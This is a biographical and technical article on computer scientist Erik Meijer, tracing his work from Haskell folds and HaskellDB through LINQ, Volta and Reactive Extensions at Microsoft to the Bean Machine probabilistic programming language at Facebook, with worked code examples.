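# Erik Meijer: his work from Haskell and LINQ to programming with AI

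## Research and teaching in functional programming

Erik Meijer, born in Curaçao in 1963, is a Dutch computer scientist. Programmers know him mostly for two things he worked on at Microsoft: LINQ, which lets people write database-style queries inside C# and Visual Basic, and Reactive Extensions, a library for handling streams of events. Both draw on the decade he had spent in universities on functional programming, a style in which a program consists of functions that compute results from inputs. His main posts:

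- 1992: doctorate, University of Nijmegen
- until 2000: associate professor, Utrecht University
- 2000 to early 2013: software architect at Microsoft, where he headed the Cloud Programmability Team
- 2013: founder of Applied Duality, a start-up
- 2015 to 2024: senior director of engineering at Facebook (now Meta)
- 2026: Leibniz Labs, where he works on checking the plans of AI agents before they run

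The dates up to 2013 come from *Dr. Erik Meijer*, a profile by TU Delft, one of the two universities where he later held a chair.

### Functions, laziness and monads

The function `double x = 2 * x` is a simple example of functional programming. It only takes a number and returns a number, so `double 3` can be replaced with 6 wherever it appears. A side effect is anything a computation does besides returning its result. Suppose `double` also added a line to a log file each time it ran. Then `double 3 + double 3` would add two lines and `2 * double 3` only one. Both would still equal 12, but a programmer could no longer swap one for the other without changing the log.

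Haskell, the language Meijer worked with through the 1990s, keeps side effects out of ordinary functions. It is also lazy, which means it computes a value only when the program needs it. For example, `[0..]` is the list of all whole numbers from zero upwards, but `take 2 [0..]` computes only the first two elements and returns `[0,1]`.

Side effects are hard to predict in a lazy language, because it computes a value only when the value is needed. If computing the third element of a list also wrote to the log, the log entry would appear only if some distant piece of code used that element. In *A History of Haskell*, Hudak, Hughes and colleagues (2007) recall that once the designers had committed to laziness, they had no real choice but to ban side effects. Looking back, they think the ban may have been the biggest benefit of laziness. At first it was mainly an embarrassment, because a program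 needs input and output to be useful, and Haskell's early methods for handling them were very clumsy.

The solution was the monad, a type that comes with rules for chaining computations. It has two operations. `return` wraps a plain value, and `>>=` (pronounced "bind") feeds the result of one computation into the next. In Haskell, `getLine` is the action of reading a line from the keyboard, and `readFile` takes a file name and returns the action of reading that file. When a program performs `getLine >>= readFile`, it reads a name and then opens the file with that name. Until then, the expression is just a value that functions can pass around without reading anything.

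Lists also form a monad, in which bind applies a function to each element and joins the results. Philip Wadler developed the idea of monads for functional programming from work by Eugenio Moggi, and Wadler and others at Glasgow then saw that it solved the problem of input and output. Meijer's contribution came later, when he found places to use monads.

### Folds and fusion

Meijer's early research belonged to a school nicknamed Squiggol, whose members wanted to derive programs from their specifications by algebra. In *Functional Programming with Bananas, Lenses, Envelopes and Barbed Wire* (1991), Meijer, Fokkinga and Paterson argued that unrestricted recursion made this difficult, because a recursive function can call itself in any pattern and no useful laws cover every case. They compared it to the `goto` statement of older languages, which let a program jump anywhere until programmers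 replaced it with loops and conditionals. Similarly, they proposed replacing unrestricted recursion with a few patterns, giving each a notation and proving laws about it once.

The best known of these patterns is the fold, or catamorphism, which they wrote between curved "banana" brackets. A fold consumes a data structure by replacing each of its constructors, the pieces that build it, with an operation or a value. Haskell builds the list `[1,2,3]` as `1 : (2 : (3 : []))`, where `:` puts an element in front of a list and `[]` is the empty list. Replacing every `:` with `+` and the `[]` with 0 gives 1 + (2 + (3 + 0)), which is 6. So `fold (+) 0` sums a list, and `fold (*) 1` multiplies its elements.

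The other items in the title are also notations. Lenses stand for the unfold, which grows a list from a seed. Envelopes stand for an unfold followed by a fold. Factorial is the standard example. Starting from 3, the unfold produces the list `[3,2,1]`, and the fold multiplies its elements to get 6. Barbed wire stands for a variant of the fold in which each step also has access to the part of the structure not yet consumed.

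What makes the notation worth having is the laws, above all the fusion law. Take a fold with operation `f` and starting value `z`, and a function `h` applied to its result. Suppose that

```
h z       = z'
h (f x y) = g x (h y)     for all x and y
```

Then `h` after `fold f z` equals the single fold `fold g z'`.

Let `h` be doubling and let the fold be the sum, so that `f` is addition and `z` is 0. The first condition gives z' = 2 × 0 = 0. For the second, 2 × (x + y) = 2x + 2y, so `g` must double its first argument and add the second, which is already doubled. Both routes give the same answer on `[1,2,3]`:

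```
double (sum [1,2,3]) = 2 * (1 + (2 + (3 + 0)))     = 12
fold g 0 [1,2,3]     = 2*1 + (2*2 + (2*3 + 0))     = 12
```

The proof is a short induction on the list. For the empty list, the two sides are `h z` and `z'`, which are equal by the first condition. For a longer list, the second condition moves `h` past the first element and onto the rest, where the same argument applies. Programmers can then check the two conditions for each new program instead of repeating the induction.

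Fusion saves very little when doubling a sum, but it saves more when the first step produces a list. Meijer and colleagues give the example of summing the squares of a list. The naive program turns `[1,2,3]` into `[1,4,9]` and then adds those numbers to get 14. Fusion combines the two steps into one fold that squares each number as it adds, so the program never builds the intermediate list.

The 1991 paper acknowledges that Richard Bird and Lambert Meertens had found the laws for lists, that Grant Malcolm had extended them to other data types, and that Ross Paterson had independently reached much the same results. *A tutorial on the universality and expressiveness of fold* (Hutton, 1999) also credits Malcolm with the first systematic use of fusion in functional programming, but traces one law, the "banana split", to Meijer. This law combines two folds over the same list into a single fold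 that returns a pair, so a program can find the sum and length of a list, and therefore its average, in one pass. However, the 1991 paper uses the same rule and attributes it to Maarten Fokkinga.

The paper's new contribution was making the theory work for lazy languages. In ordinary set theory, finite and infinite lists are different types, so a fold, which expects a finite list, cannot in general consume what an unfold produces. Meijer and colleagues moved to a setting where one type holds both, as in Haskell, so a fold can be applied to an unfold's output. In this setting values may be undefined, for instance because a computation never ends. The fusion law therefore also requires `h` to be strict, which means that it gives an undefined result for an undefined input. Doubling is strict, but a function that always returns 0 is not, because it would return 0 even where the fold never finishes.

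They conceded in their conclusion that the practical value might not be evident to every reader, but compiler writers found a use for a closely related law. GHC, the main Haskell compiler, removes intermediate lists with a rule that other researchers published in 1993. If one function builds a list and a fold consumes it, the compiler passes the fold's replacements directly to the builder. Undefined values caused problems for this rule too. Haskell later gained an operation that forces early evaluation, which, as Hudak and colleagues explain, means the rule no longer holds in every case, but GHC kept using it.

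### His part in Haskell

Meijer's speaker biography for the Enterprise AI Summit lists Haskell first among the languages he helped design. He did work on it, but as one of many contributors. Haskell began with a meeting of researchers in Portland, Oregon, in 1987, and the first report defining it came out in 1990, two years before his doctorate. Hudak and colleagues name 28 members of the Haskell Committee over its lifetime, including Meijer, whose affiliation is given as Utrecht. He is not among the six who edited a version of the report. Simon Peyton Jones and John Hughes edited Haskell 98, the stable version of 1999. Other people developed the features that set Haskell apart, such as type classes and monadic input and output.

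He was more visible as someone who showed what the language could do. With Graham Hutton he wrote a short tutorial on monadic parsing, published in 1998. A parser turns text into structure, and in this approach it is simply a function:

```
type Parser a = String -> [(a, String)]
```

A parser takes a string and returns a list of possible results, each paired with the unread text. A parser for one digit turns `"12+3"` into `[('1', "2+3")]`, and given `"x"` it returns the empty list, which means failure. Bind runs one parser and passes its result and the leftover text to the next, so a programmer can build a parser for a whole language from small ones. William Burge described parsers of this kind in a 1975 book, and Wadler brought them wider attention ten years later. Hudak and colleagues recommend the Hutton and Meijer tutorial for learning the technique, and name Parsec, by Daan Leijen,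 as probably the most widely used library for it.

Meijer turned to practical work in 1997, during a sabbatical at the Oregon Graduate Institute with Peyton Jones. In *Confessions Of A Used Programming Language Salesman*, a comic memoir he circulated in draft in 2006, he writes that this ended his "bananas" period and made him a practitioner. The internet boom was near its height, and the two wanted to write business applications in Haskell. Such applications usually keep their data in database tables, process it as objects and show it as web pages, with a different language for each. Haskell programs could barely interact with any of the three.

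So they began with calls to foreign code. At the lowest level, this requires four things. Haskell programs must be able to call foreign functions, and foreign code must be able to call Haskell functions. Haskell's memory manager must look after foreign data, and it must leave certain Haskell values in place so that foreign code can find them again. Writing the glue code by hand is tedious, so with Leijen and Sigbjorn Finne they built H/Direct, a tool that generated it from a description of the foreign library's interface. The descriptions came from COM and Corba, two standards of the time for software components. Soon afterwards the industry moved to Java and .NET, which don't need such separate descriptions, and Meijer admits that the effort never proved worthwhile. Hudak and colleagues count H/Direct as one of several such tools. Manuel Chakravarty led the effort that produced the standard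 Haskell finally adopted for foreign calls in 2003.

### HaskellDB

HaskellDB, a library for querying databases from Haskell, was the project from these years that mattered most later. In *Domain-Specific Embedded Compilers*, Leijen and Meijer (1999) presented it as one case of a general pattern for using any server that has its own language.

If a Haskell program needs all customers named Joe from a table of ten million rows, the database should do the filtering, because fetching the whole table to filter it in Haskell is impractical. But the database accepts queries only in SQL, the standard query language, so programmers tend to assemble SQL as text inside their programs, where the compiler cannot check it.

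In HaskellDB the programmer writes the condition in Haskell, as `X!name .==. constant "Joe"`. The operator `.==.` returns an expression tree, which is a piece of program held as data, instead of comparing the two values. The tree has a node labelled "equals" with two branches, one for the column `name` and one for the constant "Joe". The whole query is a monad that carries a tree, and each further step adds to that tree. Up to this point the program has not contacted the database.

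The function `runQuery` compiles the finished tree into SQL, in this case something like `SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = 'Joe'`, sends it to the database server and returns the matching rows as a Haskell list. Its type, `Query a -> IO [a]`, means that it turns a description of a query into an I/O action that yields a list.

Meijer contrasts this with the usual way of embedding a small language in Haskell, as in the parsers above, where each building block is a function that does the work itself. Such a function can only be run, whereas other software can inspect a tree and translate it before anything runs. That possibility recurs in much of his later work.

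HaskellDB's weakness was its notation. Haskell at the time could not turn its own code into data, so users had to write `.==.` for equality and wrap their constants by hand. Meijer calls the tricks behind this "subtle hacks". HaskellDB languished for years before others revived it. The idea became widely used when Meijer and his colleagues at Microsoft built it into LINQ and had the compiler create the expression trees.

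### Scripting, Mondrian and the move to Microsoft

The rest of the campaign went badly. Meijer and his collaborators built `mod_haskell`, which put a Haskell interpreter inside Apache, the leading web server. Their Haskell Server Pages let programmers nest HTML inside code and code inside HTML to any depth. HaskellScript made Haskell a scripting language for Internet Explorer, and Lambada connected it to Java. None of these projects drew many users, though the library for web pages survived as a standard Haskell package. Meijer also tried to design a separate language for XML, the text format for structured data. He describes that language as stillborn, and it made him suspect that one can overdo static typing, the checking of types before a program runs.

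Mondrian, named after the painter, was the last attempt. It reduced Haskell to functions, laziness and monads, and left everything else to Microsoft's .NET platform. Meijer likes to joke that all the world's Haskell programmers would fit in a 747 and all its Mondrian programmers in a Cessna, and that nobody would notice if either crashed. The joke was unkind to Haskell but not absurd. When Hudak and colleagues surveyed the Haskell mailing list some years later, they received almost 600 replies, only 22% of them from people working in industry. They also estimated that universities were teaching Haskell to between 5,000 and 10,000 students a year, which is more people than a 747 can carry.

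The memoir gives few real reasons why this work failed. H/Direct backed the wrong component standards, and Meijer wondered at the time whether its dependence on Windows put people off. He mostly says he is baffled by the failure of the scripting projects. One plausible reason, which his later career suggests he accepted, is that each project required working programmers to give up the language they knew before they could benefit.

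In his memoir, Meijer writes that he left academia because he evidently lacked the talent to win over the functional programmers. He therefore decided to "sell my soul" to object-oriented programming, the most popular style, and to Microsoft, the company with the largest market share. He would bring Haskell's ideas to programmers who would not adopt it, in the languages they already used. The change was a little more gradual than this account suggests, since he joined Microsoft in 2000 and was still publishing on Mondrian for .NET with two co-authors in 2001. He also wrote the memoir while working at Microsoft, shortly before LINQ appeared, so he already knew that the move had worked out.

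### Return to teaching

In 2011, while still at Microsoft, he returned to academia part-time as a professor at Delft University of Technology. TU Delft calls his chair Cloud Programming, while his Enterprise AI Summit biography calls it Big Data Engineering. He held it until 2018. Since 2013 he has also been an honorary professor of programming language design at Hutton's university, Nottingham, attached to its Functional Programming Laboratory.

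Meijer taught his largest classes online. He taught *Introduction to Functional Programming* for Delft on edX and helped teach *Principles of Reactive Programming*, about programs that respond to streams of events, on Coursera. There was reason to teach people outside universities. Fewer than half of the Haskell enthusiasts who answered Hudak and colleagues' survey had learned the language in a university course, and four in five were already experienced programmers when they took it up.

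## Microsoft: LINQ, Reactive Extensions and Volta

### From X# to LINQ

Business programs have to move data between database tables, objects and XML, a problem Meijer had tried to solve in Haskell and returned to at Microsoft. In his memoir, he calls it the Bermuda triangle of computer science.

He began with XML. He and Wolfram Schulte wrote a proposal to Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, for making XML part of C#. They called their language X#, but the marketing department would not allow the # sign, so they changed the name to Xen. It became Cω ("C omega") when they teamed up with a Microsoft group in Cambridge that was adding concurrency to C#.

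Cω extended the types of C# so that they could describe XML documents. In a class for emails, `string? Subject` made the subject optional, and a `*` after a type meant any number of items. The dot operator worked on whole collections, so `buttons.BackColor` returned the colour of every button in `buttons`. Cω also had SQL-style queries. Its compiler had rules for querying in-memory collections and remote databases, but querying any other kind of data needed a compiler plug-in.

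Meijer came to think the new types in Cω were excessive, and he writes that their "staggering complexity" revived his interest in dynamic languages. When work on Cω wound down, he and his colleague Matt Warren moved to the C# team, which was starting to design C# 3.0. LINQ kept Cω's idea of building queries into the language but dropped most of the new types.

### How a LINQ query works

In *There Is No Impedance Mismatch*, a two-page paper of 2006, Meijer explains LINQ with a query in Visual Basic. It finds the names and phone numbers of all customers older than 42:

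```
From C In Customers
Where C.Age > 42
Select C.Name, C.Phone
```

The compiler turns this into ordinary method calls, in effect:

```
Customers.Where(Function(C) C.Age > 42)
         .Select(Function(C) New With { C.Name, C.Phone })
```

`Function(C) C.Age > 42` is an unnamed function that takes a customer and returns true or false. `Where` keeps the customers for which it returns true. `Select` applies a second function that makes a record of each remaining customer's name and phone number. If Ann is 50 and Bob is 30, `Where` drops Bob and `Select` returns Ann's name and number.

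Functional programmers already had both operations, which they called filter and map. A third, `SelectMany`, is the bind of the list monad. For example, `Customers.SelectMany(Function(C) C.Orders)` returns a single collection of all the customers' orders.

Haskell can define "monad" once, as an interface that lists, parsers and database queries all implement. C# and Visual Basic cannot, because their generic types can vary the type of the items but not the kind of container. The LINQ compilers therefore rewrite a query into calls to methods with specific names, so LINQ can query any type that has those methods.

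LINQ's query syntax turned out to be more flexible than a monad interface. In *Beyond the Monad fashion (I.)*, Petricek (2011) uses it to read two numbers from the keyboard and add them, with an empty result if the user types something else. That is also a monad, though it has nothing to do with databases. But Petricek then uses LINQ's `join` keyword for idioms, a weaker structure that includes computations no monad can express, and concludes that it is wrong to call LINQ a monad. Strictly speaking he is right, although the core operators follow the monad pattern.

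### Running the query in memory or in a database

LINQ can run the customer query in two ways. If `Customers` is a collection in memory, the compiler turns `C.Age > 42` into ordinary executable code. The result is lazy, so LINQ tests no customers until the program starts to loop over the results. For each result, `Where` tests customers until it finds one older than 42.

If `Customers` stands for a database table, the compiler turns the condition into an expression tree instead. `Where` and `Select` add to the tree until it describes the whole query. When the program reads the results, the library compiles the tree into SQL like `SELECT Name, Phone FROM Customers WHERE Age > 42`, and the database does the filtering.

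The compiler chooses between code and tree based on the type that `Where` expects, so the programmer writes the same condition in both cases. The rest works as in HaskellDB, as Meijer acknowledges, but without its special operators. The compiler accepts any valid condition, including one that calls a function the programmer wrote, but the library can translate only conditions that have an equivalent in SQL. A query with any other condition fails when the program runs.

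LINQ provided a new library for building and searching XML documents within a query. Visual Basic also let programmers write XML directly in their code, with placeholders for computed values. It had been Meijer's preferred language since early 2004, partly because it let programmers use static types where possible and dynamic ones where necessary.

### Who designed LINQ

Microsoft released LINQ in 2007 as part of C# 3.0 and Visual Basic 9. Many people contributed to it. In *A Little History of Reaqtor* (2021), the engineer Bart De Smet credits the design to the C# and Visual Basic language teams and names three key people: Anders Hejlsberg (the chief designer of C#), Don Box and Meijer. OakLeaf Systems' blog post *Volta Redux by Erik Meijer’s Cloud Data Programmability Team and Reactive Extensions* (2010) calls Meijer "the Father of LINQ" and adds that many others do too.

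Meijer's main contribution seems to have been the theory behind the queries. He brought the idea that one small set of monadic operators could work on objects, tables and XML, as well as HaskellDB's method of compiling queries for a database. Microsoft gave the C# team, which included Meijer, its Outstanding Technical Achievement award in 2007.

### "The Curse of the Excluded Middle"

LINQ brought lazy queries to languages that, unlike Haskell, did not restrict side effects. In 2014, after leaving Microsoft, Meijer criticised this combination in an article called "The Curse of the Excluded Middle". One of its examples, which he owed to Gavin Bierman of Microsoft Research, filters a list of numbers twice:

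```
var numbers = new[] { 1, 25, 40, 5, 23 };
var small   = numbers.Where(LessThanThirty);
var result  = small.Where(MoreThanTwenty);
```

Both tests print a message before they answer. From the order of the lines, most programmers would expect five messages from `LessThanThirty`, followed by four from `MoreThanTwenty` for the numbers that passed. In fact nothing happens until a loop asks for the results, and then each number goes through both tests before the next one starts:

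```
1:  less than 30?   more than 20?
25: less than 30?   more than 20?   -> 25
40: less than 30?
5:  less than 30?   more than 20?
23: less than 30?   more than 20?   -> 23
```

The results are correct and only the messages are out of order. Another of his examples shows a more serious problem. A query divides 1 by each number in a list that includes zero, and the programmer has put it inside a `try` block to catch the error. But the division happens only when a later loop reads the results, after the program has left the block, so nothing catches the error.

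Meijer concluded that "mostly functional" programming does not work. He argued that removing some side effects is not enough, because programmers can often recreate them with the ones that remain. For instance, a thread that passes a value to itself in messages behaves just like a variable that changes. He wanted language designers to seriously consider Haskell's approach, in which the types show every effect.

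The article annoyed many programmers. The best reply came on the technology forum Slashdot, under CowboyRobot's post *Erik Meijer: The Curse of the Excluded Middle*, where one commenter pointed out that the article opens with concurrency, parallelism and big data, the areas where side effects cause the most trouble. The commenter found a mostly functional style "very nice" for other kinds of work. Another enjoyed mixing styles in C# with LINQ, using each where it was useful.

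This is a fair answer to the messages example, because most queries only compare and compute, so they give the same results in any order. It is a weaker answer to the division example, because few people think of division as a side effect. A programmer can avoid the problem by adding `ToList()`, which runs the query immediately, but only if they know about the problem. Haskell doesn't fully solve this either, since dividing by zero in ordinary Haskell code can also raise an error after the program has left the block meant to catch it.

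### Volta

After LINQ, Meijer turned to web applications. Around 2007 he moved to Live Labs, a Microsoft incubator, and formed the Cloud Programmability Team with Brian Beckman. *Democratizing the cloud* (Meijer, 2007), a paper for the OOPSLA conference, proposed tools that would do for the web what Visual Basic had done for Windows. Visual Basic had taken over the routine code that every Windows program needed, so that ordinary programmers could write Windows programs.

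The main tool was Volta. A web application usually runs partly on a server and partly in the browser, which at the time meant JavaScript. Programmers had to decide at the start which code would run where, then write both parts and the messages between them. If the division turned out to be slow, they had to rewrite much of the program. With Volta they wrote a single .NET program, got it working on one machine, and divided it afterwards.

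Manolescu, Beckman and Livshits (2008), in *Volta*, give the example of Word Worm, which suggests completions while the user types a word. The developers first ran all of it on one machine with a small test dictionary. Then they moved the full dictionary to the server by adding annotations. In outline, with invented names, the code looks like this:

```
[RunAt("Server")]
public class WordList
{
    public string[] Complete(string prefix) { ... }
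}
```

The ordinary C# compiler first translates the program into .NET's intermediate code. Volta then finds the annotation in that code, moves the body of `Complete` to the server and leaves a stand-in with the same name on the client. When the client calls `Complete("ele")`, the stand-in packs up the argument, sends it to the server and returns the answer. A second annotation, `Async`, creates a version of the method that does not make the client wait. The programmer passes this version a function, which Volta calls when the answer arrives.

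Volta also translated the client's half into JavaScript, so it could run in a browser without .NET. Intermediate code can jump from one instruction to another, but JavaScript has no `goto`, so Volta imitated jumps with a loop and a variable that recorded the current position. Working on intermediate code allowed Volta to handle any .NET language, whereas Google's Web Toolkit worked on source code. Volta could also add time stamps to every call between client and server, so programmers could see whether they had divided the program badly.

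Microsoft released a preview of Volta on 5 December 2007. Visual Studio Magazine's *Microsoft Sparks Volta Test For Multi-Tier App Dev* (2007) names Meijer as the project's architect, and he and his colleagues stressed that it was far from complete. According to InfoQ's *Volta* (2007), the team warned that the JavaScript was not fully optimised, the libraries did not support multithreading and moving data between client and server was slow. Meijer had shared the idea of splitting programs with others from the start, and *Tier Splitting Support For Distributed Execution Environments*, a patent application of February 2007, lists him and Beckman among its five inventors.

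Critics objected to the idea itself. InfoQ quotes a rule by the software author Martin Fowler: "Don't distribute your objects!" A call across a network can be slow or fail, and code that makes it look like a local call hides this from the programmer. Manolescu and colleagues partly agree. They say that Volta preserves what a program computes but cannot preserve its speed or the ways it can fail, and that code on the client is no longer trustworthy. They reply that the programmer still decides where to divide the program, and Volta only writes the code for it. That seems reasonable, but it means programmers still have to understand distributed systems, which partly weakens the promise of making them easy.

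Volta never became a product. Microsoft took the project's page offline on 8 September 2008 and promised that the technology would be back soon, according to the Wikipedia article *Microsoft Live Labs Volta*. OakLeaf Systems records that Microsoft had suspended the downloads by early October, though a spokesperson denied that the company was ending the project. In April 2009, The Register's *Microsoft downsizes Seadragon and Photosynth brains* reported that Microsoft had cut back Live Labs and moved staff to its product groups. Meijer's team ended up in the SQL Server organisation.

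De Smet, who joined the team in 2010, thinks JavaScript and the .NET languages were too different for the translation to work well. He sees the idea of running .NET code in the browser return in Blazor, a later Microsoft technology. Volta's most successful result was a library the team needed to make it work.

### Reactive Extensions

Suppose a Volta program displays share prices in the browser. New prices arrive constantly, and the browser cannot stop and wait for each one. .NET had events for this, but an event was only a feature of a class. Programs could not store an event in a variable or pass it to a function, so they could not filter or combine events as LINQ did with collections. After several failed attempts, the team solved this by reversing the iterator, so that the source sends each value to the program instead of the program requesting it.

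An iterator is the object that a loop uses to go through a collection. The loop calls the iterator and gets an item back, so it pulls items out at its own pace. In Reactive Extensions (Rx), the source makes the calls. It pushes each item to an observer, and the item becomes an argument instead of a result. Everything else an iterator does has a counterpart as well:

| | Iterator (pull) | Observable (push) |
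|---|---|---|
| Start | `GetEnumerator()` returns an iterator | `Subscribe(observer)` accepts an observer |
| Next item | `MoveNext()` returns true and `Current` returns the item | The source calls `OnNext(item)` |
| End | `MoveNext()` returns false | The source calls `OnCompleted()` |
| Error | `MoveNext()` throws an exception | The source calls `OnError(exception)` |

A source may call `OnNext` any number of times and may then call either `OnCompleted` or `OnError` once. `Subscribe` returns an object that the program can use to stop receiving items.

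Mathematicians call such a reversal a dual. De Smet credits Meijer and Gavin Bierman with working it out. Meijer later recalled that they took the definition of duality from Wikipedia and applied it literally, swapping the arguments and results of every method. The dual was useful because LINQ operators such as `Where`, `Select` and `SelectMany` also make sense for pushed items. LINQ's query syntax depends only on method names, so it worked without any change to the compiler.

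De Smet gives a query for the average price of a share in each hour. Slightly rearranged, for a share called ABC, it reads:

```
from hour in ticks.Where(t => t.Symbol == "ABC")
                  .Select(t => t.Price)
                  .Window(TimeSpan.FromHours(1))
from average in hour.Average()
select average
```

Suppose the program subscribes at 9:00. ABC trades at 30 at 9:10, another share trades at 120 at 9:25, and ABC trades at 32 at 9:50. `Where` drops the other share and `Select` keeps the prices, 30 and 32. `Window` starts a new stream every hour, so it produces a stream of streams. At 10:00 it completes the first stream, and `Average`, which has to wait for that stream to end, then pushes out 31. The compiler turns the two `from` lines into `SelectMany`, which joins the hourly averages into one stream. `SelectMany` is monadic bind here too, as in the list of all customers' orders.

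Events also need operators that ordinary lists do not. In a search box that fetches suggestions as the user types, the answers can come back in the wrong order, so suggestions for "el" replace those for "elephant". `Throttle` holds back a request until the user pauses, and `Switch` ignores the answers to earlier requests. Writing the same logic by hand takes a lot of error-prone code.

The main disadvantage of pushing is that the receiver no longer sets the pace, so a fast source can overwhelm it. RxJava, a later version for Java, added ways for a receiver to slow its source down. De Smet considers that design misguided and would have the receiver pull items in such cases, without making the program wait for each one. C# added language support for this kind of pulling in 2019.

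The core developers of Rx were Meijer, Wes Dyer, Jeffrey van Gogh, Danny van Velzen and De Smet, who led development of the second version. Beckman, Bierman and Daan Leijen, Meijer's co-author on HaskellDB, also contributed. In August 2009 van Gogh wrote on his blog that he had been working on Rx with Meijer, Dyer and the others for over a year. They released it to the public on 17 November. The same year, Microsoft gave Meijer its Outstanding Technical Leadership award.

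Microsoft put the two basic interfaces into .NET 4.0 and an early version of the library into Windows Phone 7. The team also adapted Rx for other languages. Van Gogh and Matthew Podwysocki wrote RxJS for JavaScript, and Aaron Lahman wrote RxCpp for C++. Netflix engineers later wrote RxJava, and Dag Brattli wrote a version for Python. By 2021, De Smet thought that most new work on Rx was happening in RxJS and RxJava. RxJS was popular because JavaScript had long lacked a standard way to handle events and delayed results. Meijer left Microsoft in early 2013 and tried to build a business on Rx.

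## Facebook: probabilistic programming and machine learning for programmers

### Applied Duality and the move to Facebook

In a talk transcribed by Amara, Meijer says he wanted to make the world "asynchronous and reactive" with Applied Duality, his start-up based on Rx. Facebook was one of his first customers. He worked there on Hack, its statically typed version of PHP, and joked that under the PHP syntax it was "really OCaml", a functional language. Later that year he began working with Netflix on RxJava. According to his Enterprise AI Summit biography, he also worked at Google on Dart's support for delayed results and streams of events.

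The start-up "failed to take off", according to the biography, which gives no reason. One likely difficulty is that Rx was free, so he had little to sell except his own time.

According to his Researchr profile, he joined Facebook's developer infrastructure organisation in October 2015. By his own account, he first modernised the company's server-side programming tools to bring them level with Java and .NET. He also founded a team that let applications subscribe to changes in the social graph, Facebook's record of people, posts and the connections between them. An application that shows a post's comment count, for example, can receive the new total whenever it changes, much as in Rx.

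He then built up Facebook's Probability group, a machine-learning team of half engineers and half researchers. VentureBeat's *Meta layoffs hit entire ML research team focused on infrastructure* quotes the group's aim of making it "radically easier for engineers to adopt machine learning techniques". The group tried to do this by building machine learning into Facebook's languages and tools.

### Probabilistic programming

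Suppose a coin lands heads 7 times in 10 tosses, and someone wants to estimate its bias *p*, the probability of heads. If every value of *p* between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule makes the probability of each value after the tosses proportional to

```
p^7 × (1 − p)^3
```

This distribution is called the posterior, and its average is (7 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 8/12, or about 0.67. The posterior also shows how uncertain the estimate is. There is an 89% chance that the coin favours heads, so ten tosses aren't enough to be sure.

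A program can get the same answer without the formula. It repeatedly picks *p* at random, simulates ten tosses, and keeps that *p* only if exactly seven are heads. It keeps about one value in eleven, and these average about 0.67. In probabilistic programming, the user writes a program that could have generated the data, and the software infers the unknown quantities from the data. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (2018), which also uses a coin's bias as an example, describes this as automating Bayesian inference.

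With realistic data, almost no simulated run matches the observations, so the software needs a better method. A common one is Metropolis-Hastings, which keeps a current value, proposes another, and compares how likely each makes the data. In the coin example, 0.7 makes seven heads about 2.3 times as likely as 0.5 does. If the proposals are random numbers between 0 and 1, the method always accepts a move from 0.5 to 0.7 and accepts the reverse move 44% of the time. After many steps, the values it has visited follow the posterior.

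### Bean Machine

The group's own language for this was Bean Machine, which Tehrani, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Bean Machine*, embedded in Python. A model of the coin looks like this:

```
@bm.random_variable
def bias():
    return dist.Beta(1, 1)          # uniform between 0 and 1

@bm.random_variable
def toss(i):
    return dist.Bernoulli(bias())   # 1 for heads, 0 for tails
```

The user supplies the results of the ten tosses separately and asks for `bias()`. Bean Machine returns a list of samples from the posterior.

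`toss(3)` is the name of a random variable, like a subscripted letter in statistics, and does not perform a toss. When `toss` refers to `bias()`, Bean Machine intercepts the call and records that `toss` depends on `bias`. It builds a graph of all such dependencies, so ordinary-looking code produces a data structure, as in LINQ. In rival languages such as Pyro and Gen, a model is a program that draws each random value as it runs, which leaves the dependencies hidden in the code.

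The graph is useful in larger models. In *Bean Machine*, which announced a beta release, Chen, Shah and colleagues (2021) give the example of temperature readings from two cities, with no record of which city each came from. The unknowns are each city's typical temperature, how much its temperature varies, and which city each reading came from. Suppose the current guesses for the typical temperatures are 78 and 52 degrees Fahrenheit, and a reading of 81 is assigned to the cooler city. Bean Machine proposes moving it to the warmer one. The graph shows that this affects the probability of only that reading, so Bean Machine recalculates that probability, most likely accepts the move, and goes on to the next variable.

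Without a graph, the software has to rerun the rest of the program after each change. Doubling the number of variables then doubles both the number of updates and the time each one takes. Tehrani and colleagues tested this on a hidden Markov model, a chain in which each hidden state depends on the one before. Bean Machine's running time rose in proportion to the chain's length, while Gen's rose with the square of that length. Gen can skip unaffected code if the user says which parts changed, but a mistake in specifying them can cause failures.

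Bean Machine updates variables separately, so the user can choose a different method for each. Methods that follow gradients work well for temperatures, but the choice between two cities has no gradient and needs another method. Users can also write their own methods. Tehrani and colleagues wrote one to locate a seismic event from the signals at several stations. It used a formula from seismology that estimates the location from a single station's signal. The method proposed locations near those estimates and found the true location much faster than a standard gradient method.

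Separate updates work poorly when variables make sense only together, because changing one alone produces an unlikely combination that the software rejects. Bean Machine can therefore update a block of variables at once. In a hidden Markov model with 50 states, 100 samples drawn with block updates had an effective sample size of 93, meaning they were as informative as 93 independent samples, compared with 30 without block updates.

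Comparisons with Stan, an established system, were less favourable. Tehrani and colleagues tried two kinds of model. One was logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome. The other was an annotation model, which estimates the true categories of items from the labels of people who make different mistakes. The last column here follows from their figures:

| Model | System | Time (seconds) | Effective samples | Effective samples per second |
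|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, 20,000 data points | Bean Machine | 196 | 446 | 2.3 |
| | Stan | 27 | 1,037 | 38 |
| Regression, 2 million data points | Bean Machine | 4,293 | 164 | 0.04 |
| | Stan | 13,903 | 1,486 | 0.11 |
| Annotation, 1,000 items | Bean Machine | 8,560 | 622 | 0.07 |
| | Stan | 104 | 487 | 4.7 |

Tehrani and colleagues point out that Bean Machine finished the large regression sooner than Stan. But Stan's samples were much more informative, and it produced more effective samples per second on all three models. A user on the Stan forum, in a thread called *Bean Machine*, noticed this and found it odd that the paper presented Bean Machine's use of PyTorch, Facebook's machine-learning library, as an advantage over Stan.

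Tehrani and colleagues blamed slow Python code and argued that their methods would carry over to faster languages, which is reasonable because the graph saves work in any language. Bean Machine also accepted the annotation model as written, whereas Stan's users had to remove the model's discrete variables by hand with some algebra. Still, anyone who only wanted results from these models in 2020 would have done better with Stan.

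To speed up inference, the team built a compiler, Bean Machine Graph. Eric Lippert had worked on C# at Microsoft before Meijer recruited him to Facebook. In his blog post *Bean Machine Retrospective, part 2* (2022), he writes that the team realised early on that it could make inference at least ten times faster by restricting the values a model could use, mostly to single numbers. The compiler translated the Python model into a form that ran without Python. Chen and colleagues report speedups of 10 to 100 times, but they call the compiler "a very experimental preview", and it supported only some models.

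Meijer is listed last among the 2020 paper's ten authors. Lippert (2020), in *Introducing Bean Machine*, especially credits Nazanin Tehrani and Nimar Arora, and says his own name is on the paper only as a courtesy. Bean Machine's design extends BLOG, a 2005 language by Brian Milch and others that already updated one variable at a time.

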